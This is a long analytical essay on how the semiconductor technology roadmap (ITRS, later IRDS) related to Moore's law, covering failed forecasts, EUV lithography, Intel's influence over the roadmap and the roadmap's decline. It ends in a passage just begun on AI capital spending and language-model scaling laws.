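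That explains the chipmakers' behavior, but not their suppliers'. A toolmaker gains nothing by being ready before its customers, so a forecast of three years between nodes should have slowed it down. It probably didn't partly because most forecasts of slowing were about distant years. Toolmakers working on the next node still had a two-year target, and a new edition of the roadmap changed the later dates before the slow period got close. The 1999 forecast did concern the next node, but given their lead times, toolmakers must have already begun or finished much of the work for chips due in 2001 when it appeared.

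Even so, these failures weaken the case that the roadmap set the pace. It seems more likely that suppliers watched their biggest customers, and gave the roadmap less weight when those customers' plans differed from it. In 2007, Intel began advertising a plan called "tick-tock", with a new manufacturing node one year and a new processor design the next, so suppliers could see its schedule directly.

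The slowdown came when cost and difficulty gave firms less reason to race to the next node. Flamm dates the end of the two-year cycle to the 14-nanometre node of 2014. Intel's next node took about five years, and the company formally gave up tick-tock in its annual report for 2016. Some firms that design chips and pay others to make them had complained since about 2012 that new nodes no longer made transistors cheaper. Two of them, Nvidia and AMD, skipped a node and kept their graphics chips on the 28-nanometre process for five years.

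### Steady progress elsewhere, and its price in research

Many technologies have improved at a steady rate without anything like the chip roadmap. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (Benson and Magee, 2018) cites earlier work by Magee and colleagues that found roughly constant rates of improvement in a range of technologies, from 3.1 to 65 percent a year. *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) used cost and production figures for 62 technologies, including chemicals, solar cells and chips. It found that costs tended to fall exponentially with time, and that this rule predicted future costs nearly as well as a learning curve based on cumulative output.

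So a smooth exponential is not in itself a sign of coordination. These comparisons are less informative about the 1990s, when the question is why an existing trend became steeper. In *How Predictable Is Technological Progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2016) model each technology as a steady trend with random shocks whose effects last. In such a model, a technology can improve faster than its trend for several years without any special cause. Disk drives are a more direct comparison, because IBM's response to its smaller competitors suggests that rivalry alone can produce an acceleration at least as large as the one in chips.

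Research effort also rose steeply while chips improved at a steady pace. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling the density of chips took about 18 times as many researchers by the mid-2010s as in the early 1970s, an increase of roughly 7 percent a year. Moore's law held only because firms kept hiring more people, which makes it quite different from a forecast that comes true because of physics.

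The growth in effort fits a self-fulfilling forecast and ordinary competition equally well. A firm that expects its rivals to deliver a new node on time will spend what it must to keep up, as long as it can still make a profit. But customers who would pay for better chips gave firms a reason to spend more with or without a schedule. The growth began two decades before the roadmap, which suggests that the roadmap was at most one reason for it. The roadmap may also have saved money, if it stopped several laboratories from working on the same problem while another went unsolved, but we can't tell that from the total number of researchers.

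### A defensible range

At one extreme, the roadmap had no effect on the pace, because Intel's catch-up and competition from Asia would have produced two-year nodes anyway. At the other, it caused the entire speed-up, which would account for about 8 to 17 percent of the fall in microprocessor prices in the late 1990s, or somewhat more counting the extra speed of smaller transistors. The roadmap could have added at most five to eight percentage points to the yearly decline in cost per transistor.

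The roadmap probably caused some but not all of the speed-up. Intel had begun to move faster before the roadmap existed, and firms ignored the roadmap when it set a slower pace. But Intel could not have kept up its pace after 1997 unless dozens of suppliers had the next set of machines ready, and the roadmap's main purpose was to help them do so. A reasonable guess is that the roadmap accounts for a quarter to a half of the speed-up, or about 2 to 8 percent of the fall in microprocessor prices. This is a judgement, and someone who gave more weight to competition could fairly put the roadmap's share near zero.

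Even a modest increase in pace compounds over time. Over sixteen years, a new node every three years would have made chips about 40 times as dense, while the actual pace of one every two years made them about 256 times as dense. If the roadmap caused a quarter to a half of the difference in pace, chips at the end of that period were about 1.6 to 2.5 times as dense as they would have been without it.

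## Which roadmap forecasts failed although the industry planned by them?

The last column of the 1992 roadmap predicted what chip production would look like in 2007. Only three of its eight main rows came true, although companies planned by that table and its successors for 15 years. If publishing a target were enough to bring it about, most of the column should have come true.

### Scoring the 1992 table

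The forecasts below come from the table that Spencer and Seidel reproduce. The outcomes are approximate, because firms reached each generation at different times.

| | Forecast for 2007 | Outcome in 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest feature | 100 nm | About 65 nm |
| Logic gates per chip | 20 million | Reached, on much smaller chips |
| Wafer diameter | 200 to 400 mm | 300 mm |
| DRAM capacity | 16 Gb | 1 Gb was standard, 2 Gb was just arriving |
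| DRAM chip area | 1,000 mm² | Well under 200 mm² |
| SRAM capacity | 4 Gb | Less than a tenth of that |
| Logic chip area | 1,250 mm² | Mostly 100 to 350 mm², at most about 600 mm² |
| Wafer-processing cost per cm² | $3.50, falling | Rising |

Feature sizes shrank sooner than the roadmap had forecast. According to Semiconductor Digest, the 1999 edition expected 100-nanometre lines in 2005, and the 2001 edition moved that date up to 2003, four years earlier than the date forecast in 1992.

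Memory capacity fell short of the forecast by a factor of 8 to 16, even though the lines on the chips were finer than planned. The 1992 planners had expected memory chips to grow to 1,000 square millimetres. But a lithography machine prints one rectangular field at a time, and by 1999 the largest fields measured 800 square millimetres, too small for either that memory chip or the 1,250-square-millimetre logic chip. In 2001 the ITRS lithography group warned that fields this large were becoming very expensive and called for a reduction to 572 square millimetres.

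The 2001 edition forecast that a newly introduced 16-gigabit DRAM would measure 568 square millimetres in 2007, which might just have fitted in an exposure field. For volume production, the edition called for at least two chips per field, so it forecast a 4-gigabit chip of 183 square millimetres, and even that was too ambitious. Memory is a commodity, and makers compete on the cost of each bit. A customer who wanted 16 gigabits could buy 16 ordinary one-gigabit chips. I think the forecast failed mostly because of a lack of demand for very large chips.

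The SRAM forecast was further off. An SRAM cell normally uses six transistors, so at the density the 2001 edition expected for 2007, four gigabits would have covered about 31 square centimetres of silicon, roughly five times the area of the largest processors. By contrast, 20 million logic gates of four transistors each would have needed only about half a square centimetre.

Chipmakers rarely publish their processing costs, but the direction of the error is clear. In a 2001 talk recorded in the National Academies' *Productivity Trends in the Semiconductor Industry*, Robert Doering of Texas Instruments presented a projection, based mainly on the roadmap, that the cost per square centimetre would rise gradually from 1999 to 2014. Intel's figures for 2002 to 2012, described earlier, also show an increase.

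### Clock speeds and heat

The 1992 table did not forecast clock speed. Later editions of the roadmap did, and those forecasts were much less accurate than any in the table above. Design & Reuse's *Processor technology pace may slightly accelerate in 2001 technology roadmap* (2001) gives the 1999 edition's figures. The ITRS raised them in its next full edition, about three years before clock speeds stopped rising.

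| Year | 1999 edition (GHz) | 2001 edition (GHz) | Fastest new Intel desktop processors (GHz) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| 2005 | 4.15 | 5.2 | 3.8 |
| 2007 | – | 6.7 | About 3 |
| 2010 | – | 11.5 | Under 4 |
| 2016 | – | 28.8 | Just over 4 |

The 2001 figures are for the fastest local circuits on a chip, which can run faster than signals that cross the whole chip. IBM also sold server processors that reached about 5 gigahertz. Neither fact explains much of the gap, which had grown to nearly sevenfold by 2016.

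Keast (2006), of MIT Lincoln Laboratory, noted in slides from September that processor speed had stalled for the first time in 35 years. Naffziger (2006) listed power limits among the causes.

The energy a transistor uses each time it switches is proportional to its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt) times the square of the voltage. If engineers shrink every dimension by a factor of 1.4, capacitance falls by the same factor. If they can also lower the voltage by 1.4, the energy per switch falls by about 2.7. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, and each can switch 1.4 times as often. This offsets the energy saving, so a square millimetre of chip gives off about as much heat as before.

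If the voltage cannot be lowered, the energy per switch falls only by a factor of 1.4, and the heat from each square millimetre doubles with every node. This is roughly what happened. Keast calculates that lowering the supply voltage from five volts to one had by itself cut power 25-fold, but projections for the next 15 years showed the voltage falling only to half a volt.

Engineers could not keep lowering the voltage because very small transistors leak current even when they are off, and the leakage gets worse if the transistor has to switch on at a lower voltage. The insulation also could not get much thinner. In the National Academies report, Doering described an experimental Intel transistor whose insulating layer was less than three atomic layers thick, so thin that electrons passed straight through it.

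The ITRS made its large cut to the clock-speed forecasts only in 2007, when it lowered expected growth to about 8 percent a year. By the time of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2012 Update* (2012), its design group thought chips needed growth of only 4 percent a year.

The earlier numbers can be defended as requirements rather than predictions, since the roadmap was meant mainly to guide research and missing a research target doesn't refute it. That is a fair defence of the people who wrote the tables, but it doesn't support the view that a shared target brings about its own success. The ITRS said in 2001 that firms often treated its main figures as targets to beat. Customers wanted faster processors, and Intel and AMD advertised clock speed. The same pressures had helped to bring finer lines ahead of schedule, yet clock speeds stayed near 4 gigahertz.

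### The wafer that too few companies needed

Physics was much less of an obstacle to larger wafers. A wafer 450 millimetres across has 2.25 times the area of a 300-millimetre one, so a factory can make more than twice as many chips from each wafer. In 2001 the ITRS forecast that manufacturers would first need the larger size in 2013.

According to the ITRS 2012 update, SEMATECH's manufacturing arm concluded in 2007 that the industry needed to cut costs by 30 percent and production time by half to stay on its historical path. It studied improvements to 300-millimetre factories, found that they would not save enough money, and started a 450-millimetre programme that July. In May 2008 Intel, Samsung and TSMC (the Taiwanese firm that makes chips for other companies) announced that they would work on it together. They planned a shared pilot line in 2012 and first production in 2015 or 2016.

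By 2012 the move to 450-millimetre wafers had most of what a coordinated change should need. Suppliers had agreed on standards for carriers and loading ports at an earlier stage than they had for 300-millimetre wafers. Five chipmakers and the state of New York had begun to invest $4.4 billion. But the date for high-volume production had already slipped to 2017 or 2018. The chipmakers later shelved the plan, and the industry still uses 300-millimetre wafers.

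The most likely explanation is that chipmakers would have received most of the benefit while toolmakers did most of the work. If a new machine handles as many wafers an hour as the old one, a factory needs only 44 percent as many machines for the same output. Toolmakers would have had to redesign almost every product to sell fewer machines, and would have earned less unless prices rose enough to compensate. Only a handful of companies could afford such a factory, so there were also few possible buyers. Chipmakers could keep using the wafers they had.

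### EUV was always a few years away

Forecasts for EUV lithography were right that it would arrive but badly wrong about when. Finer lines generally require light of a shorter wavelength. From the early 2000s, leading factories used ultraviolet light of 193 nanometres, while EUV uses 13.5. Ordinary lenses and air absorb EUV light, so the machine has to focus it with mirrors in a vacuum.

CSET's *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* dates the fundamental research on EUV lithography to 1981. According to Nanowerk (2014), people in the late 1990s expected EUV to be ready for the 65-nanometre node. Halfhill (2003) reported that Intel planned to start pilot production at 45 nanometres, and SemiWiki describes a talk that compared the industry's forecasts from 2003 and 2005. Lange, Müller-Seitz and colleagues (2013) followed the development of EUV for almost a decade and give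 another set of dates in *Financing Innovations in Uncertain Networks*.

| When the forecast was made | Expected date |
|---|---|
| 1997 (SEMATECH, in Lange and colleagues) | 2005–07, after 8 to 10 years of development |
| Late 1990s (Nanowerk) | 2005–06 |
| 2001 (Doering, in National Academies) | Commercial machine by 2008 or earlier |
| February 2003 (Intel, in Halfhill) | Pilot production in 2007–08 |
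| 2003 (SemiWiki) | 2009 |
| 2005 (SemiWiki) | 2011 |
| 2012 (Lange and colleagues) | 2013 |

Samsung began making chips with EUV in 2018, and TSMC followed in 2019. The IRDS (2020) notes that factories were "finally" using EUV in volume after it had been on industry roadmaps since 2001.

The roadmap itself kept moving EUV to later nodes. A correction to the ITRS's *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors 2003 Edition* (2003) added EUV to the options for 45-nanometre memory, which the 2001 schedule had placed in 2010. Neisser and Wurm (2012) point out in *ITRS lithography roadmap* that the industry was supposed to choose a method for 22-nanometre processors and DRAMs by the end of 2012. Yet the list of candidates had not shrunk since 2009.

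The worst technical problem was the weak light source. A weak source takes longer to expose each wafer, so an expensive machine processes fewer of them. In 2012 the ITRS reported that source power was far behind the original plans and warned of a cost crisis if it did not catch up. Manufacturers also lacked defect-free masks and light-sensitive coatings that were both fast and precise enough.

The industry could tolerate the delay because engineers kept improving the older method. They put liquid between the lens and the wafer, which sharpened the image, and then printed dense patterns in two or more passes. These improvements also put an end to a rival technology that used light with a wavelength of 157 nanometres, which the forecasters of 2003 had expected in 2007. Doering remembered that when he joined Texas Instruments, engineers thought lithography with light would stop working at about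 one micrometre. By 2001 it was printing lines a tenth as wide. One reason people worked so hard to extend the old method may have been that they feared it would soon fail, in which case the forecast of its failure was partly self-defeating.

### Who paid to fill the gaps

EUV suppliers needed more than a published date to persuade them to invest. Lange and colleagues studied this through 111 interviews at chipmakers, suppliers and other organisations in the United States, Europe and Japan. Only one or two companies in the world could make some of the parts, and the others could be worthless if one was missing. A small supplier that developed its part on time could still go bankrupt waiting for everyone else. Chipmakers therefore paid suppliers to fill roadmap gaps, sometimes individually and sometimes through consortia.

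After the US Department of Energy stopped funding EUV research in 1996, Intel set up the EUV LLC, a consortium with AMD, Motorola and three national laboratories. It was the first big collective effort on EUV and had a budget of $250 million. In 2001 it produced a working prototype, which convinced many suppliers that EUV was worth their attention. Until about 2000, the favourite had been a method that used electrons instead of light.

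SEMATECH then paid for parts that the industry needed but that would never sell in large numbers. One interviewee said a company might spend heavily on a new tool for making masks and then sell only four or five. A British firm, Exitech, tried to build a microscope for inspecting EUV masks and failed. The German optics company Zeiss was reluctant to take over without enough orders, so SEMATECH formed a separate partnership of six firms to pay for the work, and Zeiss agreed in 2010. Some SEMATECH members had little interest in EUV, so the others won their support by backing projects that those members wanted.

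Intel also paid suppliers directly, and two of its managers published the rule it used. If Intel expected little profit and little advantage over competitors from filling a gap, it tried to get a consortium to pay. If it expected an advantage but little profit, it preferred a joint development project. If it expected a good profit, it bought a stake in the supplier, and it added a development agreement if it also expected an advantage.

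Intel backed three companies to develop the light source, each with a different design, and expected at least one to succeed. Only ASML, a Dutch maker of lithography machines, was developing a complete EUV system, and Intel did not want to depend on one seller. In 2002 it bought £80 million of bonds from Nikon, which agreed to start work on EUV.

This money could change a supplier's decision without changing its view of the forecast. In the two-firm game described earlier, a toolmaker goes fast only if it thinks its partner is at least 50 percent likely to do the same. If the chipmaker promises it an extra payoff of 1 for going fast, whatever else happens, that minimum drops to 33 percent, and with an extra 2 it drops to 17 percent.

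A supplier told the researchers in 2006 that Intel had probably spent $100 million to $150 million of its own money on EUV, out of about $1.6 billion invested in total. That is a guess, but it suggests that a lead firm could draw in much more than it spent. Some interviewees said that suppliers would not have started without outside funding. They may be right, though companies that receive subsidies have a reason to call them essential.

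### One deal with ASML, two outcomes

The largest individual investments came in 2012. ASML did not want to bear all the risk of EUV when its customers would gain most from it, so it offered to sell its three biggest customers up to a quarter of the company. According to Lange and colleagues, Intel bought 15 percent for $3.1 billion, TSMC 5 percent for $1.03 billion and Samsung 3 percent for $630 million. They also promised $1.7 billion for ASML's research, including $1 billion from Intel. In return, they would receive the first machines.

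The same three customers funded research on both EUV and 450-millimetre wafers, at the same supplier and in the same year, but only EUV reached production. This is about as close to a controlled comparison as the history of chips offers, although EUV received most of the research money.

A chipmaker that didn't adopt 450-millimetre wafers could keep using 300-millimetre factories that worked well. Without EUV, however, it would have to use the older method to print each layer in more and more passes, which Lange and colleagues thought would be prohibitively expensive. The need for EUV grew with every node, so customers kept paying through years of missed dates. Engineers were also able to fix EUV's weak light source, whereas they could not fix the heat problem.

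Shared belief therefore seems able to attract money and get companies to prepare for the same date, but it could not make a 29-gigahertz processor run cool or give toolmakers a good reason to build for larger wafers. EUV is consistent with this, because it was physically possible and had buyers who badly wanted it. Belief may still have mattered a good deal, since the money might otherwise have stopped after the first few delays. But persistence alone would not have been enough, because the electron method and the 157-nanometre machines failed even though they once had influential believers too.

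The wrong dates also put suppliers at risk of preparing too early. A supplier that relied on the 2003 forecast and had its part ready for 2009 would have waited about nine years before any factory needed it in volume.

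## What did the roadmap cost, who gained from it, and why did it lose its hold?

Wrong dates in the roadmap hurt suppliers that prepared too early. Critics have said more about the roadmap's effects when its dates were right. It concentrated research on one technology, and some companies had much more influence than others over its contents.

### Research that did not fit

The roadmap was a plan for CMOS, the standard silicon technology, and it drew university research in the same direction. Khan's dissertation, *Scaling Moore's Wall* (2017), describes how the SRC, which distributed the companies' university grants, rearranged its research programme to match the chapters of the 1994 edition, and how academic research then moved towards the industry's most pressing short-term problems.

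The organisers knew this was a risk. The 1994 edition had a section called "Needs Not Addressed", which encouraged research on new devices and warned that too few people were studying how small a transistor could get. An analysis for the SIA and the SRC soon afterwards found that neither industry nor government was spending enough on long-term research. But the 1997 edition barely mentioned "post-shrink" devices.

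In the late 1990s chipmakers, suppliers and the Defense Department began funding university centres where professors would have more say over research topics. Khan finds that for most of the next decade the money still went to silicon, which is somewhat at odds with blaming the roadmap itself for the narrow focus. These professors had worked with the industry for years, and their own interests were probably already close to the roadmap's priorities.

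The roadmap had room for any material that improved a silicon transistor but much less for a device that would replace one, so the complaint that it left out other materials is also only partly fair. In the 2000s, when shrinking alone no longer brought the usual gains, manufacturers added new insulators and metal gates to their transistors and strained the silicon crystal to help electrons move faster.

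Moore's law also pushed some academics away from silicon. Mody (2016), in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law*, covers cases such as Stanford's electrical engineers in the Vietnam era, IBM's work on alternatives to semiconductors, and the vision of a computer built from molecules. Mody finds that Moore's law affected American science in several ways: research communities formed around radical alternatives to silicon, including superconducting computers; universities gained new institutions for making very small structures; and other disciplines adapted the chip industry's techniques.

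In his IEEE Spectrum essay, Mody adds that Moore led the move away from basic research inside companies. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory floor and turned results into products within months. Intel left long-range work to firms like IBM and RCA, and its success encouraged other chipmakers to pass that work to universities, consortia and equipment makers. This makes the roadmap's influence on universities more worrying, because fewer company laboratories were left to explore what the universities dropped.

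### Were better technologies lost?

The best evidence comes from the ITRS's own search for a successor to the silicon transistor. Between 2001 and 2013 it reviewed more than 20 candidates for logic chips, including molecular devices and switches that use electron spin. The 2003 edition concluded that none was viable. It relied on a calculation by SRC researchers that no switch that works by moving electrons, even an entirely new kind, could be much smaller or faster than the best possible CMOS, mainly because nobody could remove the heat quickly enough.

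In 2005 six US chipmakers founded the Nanoelectronics Research Initiative to demonstrate a replacement that could be ready around 2020. Its researchers estimated each candidate's switching speed, energy use and size in standard circuits. When Khan finished in 2017, neither the initiative nor anyone else had found a replacement.

A search of more than a decade should have found any plainly better alternative, so its failure to find one is mild evidence that the roadmap did not suppress one. But the search had only about $20 million a year in public and private money, a tenth of SEMATECH's budget when the government was paying half. Few of the candidates had working prototypes. The tests also used tasks that suit CMOS, which could hide the strengths of, say, a device that keeps its data when the power is off. The industry also wanted any new device to be compatible with CMOS, which further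 limited the candidates.

It is harder to rule out that some technology would have overtaken silicon if it had received the same decades of investment. Such a technology would probably have failed these tests too, since they compared a laboratory idea with a mature product. But its existence is conjecture. To support the claim, someone would have to name a device that funders rejected because of the roadmap and that later succeeded with other money, and none of the logic devices in Khan's survey had done so by 2017. Other funding was available. Many of the candidates began in the old corporate laboratories and survived on military funding, and the US defence research agency DARPA put $80 million into its beyond-silicon programmes in 2005 and 2006.

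The case that the industry neglected chip design is stronger. When Google announced a processor built only for machine learning, it said the chip was 100 times better on some measures than those on general sale, although Google had used an older manufacturing process. Designers could presumably have built more specialised chips earlier, but they had little reason to while general-purpose processors were improving fast enough to catch up soon. The fast pace of improvement is more to blame for this neglect than the roadmap, which probably caused only part of that pace, as estimated earlier.

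### Why competitors built nearly the same factories

Chipmakers that planned from the same roadmap tables and bought from the same suppliers ended up with nearly identical manufacturing processes. Lécuyer reports that Dirk Bartelink, a manager at Hewlett-Packard, defended this similarity in 1995, arguing that it allowed suppliers to build tools chipmakers could afford.

The arithmetic supports him. Suppose a new machine costs $200 million to develop and five chipmakers each want 20 of them. If all five accept the same design, development adds $2 million to the price of each machine. If each chipmaker insists on its own version, and every version costs $200 million to develop, development adds $10 million. Development costs for chipmaking machines rose with every generation, so the saving from sharing a design grew.

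Judging by the title of his article, "The Roadmap Can Help Collaborations, but Should not Stamp out Competition", Bartelink had some reservations about the arrangement. When everyone has the same process, a firm gains little from inventing a better one. IBM spent decades on basic research into copper wiring for chips. Khan notes that within a few years of IBM's success, other firms were using copper too, many without having done such research. Chip buyers benefited, but companies had reason to hesitate before funding another long research programme.

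Standard equipment also helped newcomers. A contract manufacturer could buy the latest machines and offer an up-to-date process to companies that designed chips but had no factories. Those companies later helped make the roadmap unnecessary.

### Who steered the document

Lécuyer calls the roadmap system an "innovation cartel", one whose members agreed on the direction and pace of research rather than on prices or output. According to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, the way Moore and his successors managed the roadmaps helped Intel dominate the industry until the mid-2010s.

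The word "cartel" fits the direction of research better than its pace. A cartel normally restrains its members, but chipmakers kept beating the roadmap's dates, and nobody punished them for it. Prices also fell steeply in the roadmap's first decade. Chipmakers had less freedom over direction, because a lithography method needs so many suppliers that the industry could hardly afford to develop several.

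Müller-Seitz and Sydow (2012), in *Manoeuvring between Networks to Lead*, examine how Intel influenced that choice. They conducted 83 interviews and attended industry conferences. No firm formally led SEMATECH, where every member had one vote. IBM had once been the most influential member, and it favoured printing chips with electrons. Intel wanted EUV, and by the 2000s it was leading in practice.

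Intel's methods were mostly indirect. It issued press releases just before or during conferences and often sent the largest delegation, whose members repeated the message in the corridors. At the end of one SEMATECH conference, an Intel employee on assignment to the consortium presented a survey of members' views on the competing technologies. Several people in the audience grumbled about how he interpreted the results, and one told the researchers that it was "impressive how the survey results are interpreted to foster EUV".

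Intel was meanwhile directing part of its own supply chain. Its investment arm, Intel Capital, bought stakes in firms such as the Italian optics maker Media Lario, which was to help fill EUV's roadmap gaps. It also trained their staff and took part in their supervisory boards. Other investors saw its money as a sign that a technology was worth backing, and a former manager at Media Lario recalled that "with Intel Capital came 'Mama Intel'". Intel's investments in suppliers and its part in shaping the roadmap strengthened each other. Suppliers and investors took the roadmap as a sign that EUV was worth the risk, and their progress gave Intel a better argument for the next edition.

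Müller-Seitz and Sydow found that the roadmap helped Intel so much because people assumed it was impartial. When a company predicts success for the option it prefers, it is advertising, but the same prediction looks like the industry's honest opinion in a document that hundreds of experts have approved.

A hypothetical example shows how much a company could gain by influencing the roadmap's forecast. Suppose the chance that the industry adopts EUV is 15 percent plus 0.7 times the chance that the roadmap announces. A forecast of 50 percent would then still be right after people reacted to it. If a company with a stake in EUV got the roadmap to announce 70 percent instead, the true chance would rise to 64 percent. If EUV's adoption would earn the company an extra $1 billion, the exaggeration would raise its expected earnings by $140 million. The forecast would be only six points too high, an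 error nobody could detect from a single outcome. A company that preferred electron-based lithography could lower the true chance to 36 percent by getting the roadmap to announce 30 percent.

This doesn't show that the industry chose badly, since EUV worked and the electron method might not have. The evidence comes from interviews and observation, which show how Intel sought influence more clearly than how much it changed the roadmap's text. Intel's rivals also benefited. ASML sold them EUV machines, and Samsung and TSMC were making chips with them years before Intel did so in volume in 2023.

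Intel's involvement was also public. According to Khan, Paolo Gargini, Intel's director of technology strategy, was a key architect of the national roadmap and led the US delegation to the international one. The people who knew most about the next generation of chips mostly worked for companies with a stake in it, so a committee without such interests would have known much less.

### Why the ITRS ended

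The last edition of the ITRS came out in July 2016. SEMATECH and the SRC had not sponsored the roadmap since the 2013 edition, and SEMATECH stopped operating as a separate organisation in 2015. The SIA withdrew after the final edition.

The official history, *What is the IRDS™?*, comes from the IEEE, the engineers' professional body that took over the roadmap. It says the organisers decided in December 2012 to restructure the roadmap because phones and tablets had changed the industry. They set up seven teams, on topics including wireless connections and combining different kinds of chip in one package. These topics went so far beyond silicon transistors that a broad scientific organisation seemed a better host, and the IRDS began under the IEEE in May 2016.

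That is probably true, but it doesn't explain why the sponsors stopped paying. Khan puts more weight on the shrinking number of firms that needed the roadmap. In 2001, 29 companies made chips with the most advanced process of the day. By 2015, only eight did. With 29 chipmakers and 50 important suppliers, 1,450 pairs of firms might have to compare plans, and a public schedule replaces many of those discussions. With eight chipmakers and the same 50 suppliers, there are 400 pairs. EUV had one supplier of complete machines and a handful of customers, three of which had bought shares in the supplier.

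The consortia changed in the same way, as companies at the SRC and at imec, a research centre in Belgium, increasingly earmarked their money for their own projects. Because they shared less research, they had less need for a common list of what to research.

The industry had also split between companies that design chips and contract manufacturers, such as TSMC, that make them. A designer without a factory needs to know what its manufacturer will offer and when, so an industry average is not much use to it. The SRC struggled to recruit these design firms.

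Chip buyers also stopped wanting the same things. When the SRC began in 1982, the biggest buyers were computer makers, which all wanted faster processors and cheaper memory. Several, including IBM, Honeywell and Hewlett-Packard, were early members. By the mid-2000s, phones were the fastest-growing market. Phone makers still paid for advanced processes but kept most of the profit, so their chips sold for much less than similar computer chips. Then the largest customers began to design their own chips, Apple from 2008 and Amazon from 2015, and Google and Microsoft turned to specialised chips for their data centres. Khan found that these companies did not belong to the old consortia and were not interested in joining.

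The ITRS tried to plan for more varied products, such as sensors and radio chips. *Industry-Wide Technology Road Mapping in Double Unknown* says this was difficult because the experts didn't know which technologies would succeed or which uses would create demand for them. They had known both for memory chips, since everyone wanted more bits for less money and a smaller cell would provide them. Medical sensors have no similar rule that a roadmap could extend 15 years ahead.

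Rising costs made all this worse. The Potomac Institute's *The Death of Moore's Law* reproduces Linley Group figures that show the cost per transistor rising after the 28-nanometre node. Intel disputed this for its own chips, but its new nodes also began to arrive late. Intel had been the largest customer for new equipment and the roadmap's most active supporter, so its delays probably weakened the schedule more than another firm's would have.

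The roadmap seems to have lost its influence mainly because fewer companies had a reason to follow the same path. The number of leading firms had been falling since the early 2000s, and costs were a problem before the sponsors left. This order of events suggests that the end of joint planning did not cause Moore's law to slow.

Khan still regards its loss as serious. Under the old schedule, companies in every industry could see what computers would be able to do in five years, and anyone could buy those computers, whereas a chip that Google designs for its own data centres mainly helps Google. Khan wanted governments to pay for many competing attempts to replace silicon, and to involve software and system companies as well as chipmakers.

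### Chip roadmaps in 2025 and 2026

The IRDS continues, and Gargini was still its chairman for the 2024 edition. IEEE's *IRDS™ Roadmap* lists a 2025 update as the latest version. The IEEE's *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems (IRDS™) 2024 Edition* (2024) still forecasts the needs of high-volume logic and memory production 15 years ahead. It also covers the environmental footprint of factories and computing for autonomous machines, which have little to do with the next node. The IRDS's partners include a Japanese roadmap committee and the European SiNANO Institute.

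The roadmap's main readers now seem to be researchers and specialists. For example, *International Roadmap for Devices and Systems 2024 Metrology* (Obeng, Mansfield and colleagues, 2025), a chapter released through the US standards agency, NIST, is meant to guide measurement scientists and equipment makers and to provide material for standards bodies. A public roadmap still works well for problems that every factory shares, such as measurement.

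Governments have also become interested in roadmaps again as they subsidise domestic chip production. In the United States, the SRC led the Microelectronics and Advanced Packaging Technologies Roadmap, published in 2023 with support from NIST. It covers packaging, meaning how several chips are joined into one product, at length. Such a roadmap can guide public research money, but it has no obvious influence on when TSMC opens a factory.

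Of the long-range schedules, the trade press follows imec's most closely. The 2026 version includes a "0.3-nanometre" node by 2038, according to Tom's Hardware. Wccftech reports that the schedule continues to nodes below 0.2 nanometres in 2046, and points out that the years do not indicate when production will start.

| Roadmap | Who writes it | What a date means |
|---|---|---|
| IRDS | Volunteer experts, under the IEEE | When mass production is expected to need something |
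| imec's logic roadmap | One research centre that works with chipmakers and suppliers | A stage in research, ahead of production |
| Manufacturers' roadmaps | Each company for itself | When that company plans to offer a process |

Manufacturers announce their own nodes. TSMC, for example, presents its schedule to customers at an annual symposium. Semiconductor Engineering's *TSMC Tech Symposium 2025* (2025) describes how the April 2025 schedule updated the previous year's. Tom's Hardware reports that companies now typically introduce a new generation every three years and an improved version in each year between. TSMC began producing N3B in 2023, N3E in 2024 and N3P in 2025. The 1992 and 1994 roadmaps also assumed three years between generations, but each generation now brings a smaller reduction in size.

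Node names no longer correspond to any measurement. PC Gamer describes an industry roadmap that forecasts no true 10-nanometre features until 2039, though companies have sold "3-nanometre" chips for years. On imec's roadmap, the spacing between neighbouring transistor gates stops shrinking in 2030, but the numbers in the node names keep falling. Two companies' nodes can therefore have the same name but differ in density, and each company can find grounds to claim it was first. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) notes that Samsung could claim to be the first to sell transistors with gates on all sides, in 2022, because it had used them in a cryptocurrency chip. Samsung's first mainstream product with these transistors arrived in late 2025.

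Companies don't even agree on what should improve. In a trade-magazine editorial, Alsop (2026) writes that Huawei, under the constraints it faces, has proposed its own new scaling rule, while TSMC is extending the existing approach. He expects no single law to govern the industry again.

Companies still do some shared planning where they cannot avoid it. Every leading manufacturer that wants EUV must buy from ASML, which runs a joint laboratory with imec for its newest machines. Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* reports that ASML shipped the first of these to Intel for research in December 2023, and that a version for commercial production passed its acceptance tests at Intel's Oregon site two years later. The next type of machine first appeared on an ASML roadmap at an imec conference in 2024. Suppliers of mirrors or light-sensitive coatings can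 still plan by dates like these, but the dates depend on one toolmaker and a few customers.

A company's date for a new process is closer to a commitment than the ITRS's dates were, because customers design products for a particular process and cannot easily move them to another. But the date applies only to that company. Intel planned a node called 20A for 2024 and cancelled it, while TSMC introduced N3E that year as planned.

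## Do forecasts already steer investment in AI?

AI companies and their cloud providers are now among the biggest buyers of advanced chips, and they have no joint roadmap. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025, with over $800 billion projected for 2026. By late October 2026, the five had also committed to more than $3 trillion in future payments, made up of $1.3 trillion in leases and $1.9 trillion in other purchases, according to Bloomberg's count as reported in IT之家's *AI基建掀起军备竞赛* (2026). Not all of this is for data centres. Meta's figure, for example, includes consumer hardware.

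Three published forecasts might guide investment in AI as Moore's law did in chips. One relates a model's error to the amount of computing used to train it, another tracks the length of tasks that AI can complete, and the third predicts dates for human-level AI.

### Scaling laws inside the labs

Language models learn by predicting the next piece of text, and their error measures how badly they do it. A scaling law is the finding that this error falls as a power of the computing used in training:

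error = k / C^0.05

Here C is the amount of computing and k is a constant. The exponent of 0.05 is close to the one Jared Kaplan and colleagues estimated in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). Ten times as much computing divides the error by 10^0.05, or about 1.12, which lowers it by about 11 percent. Halving the error takes 2^20 times as much computing, or about a million times as much.

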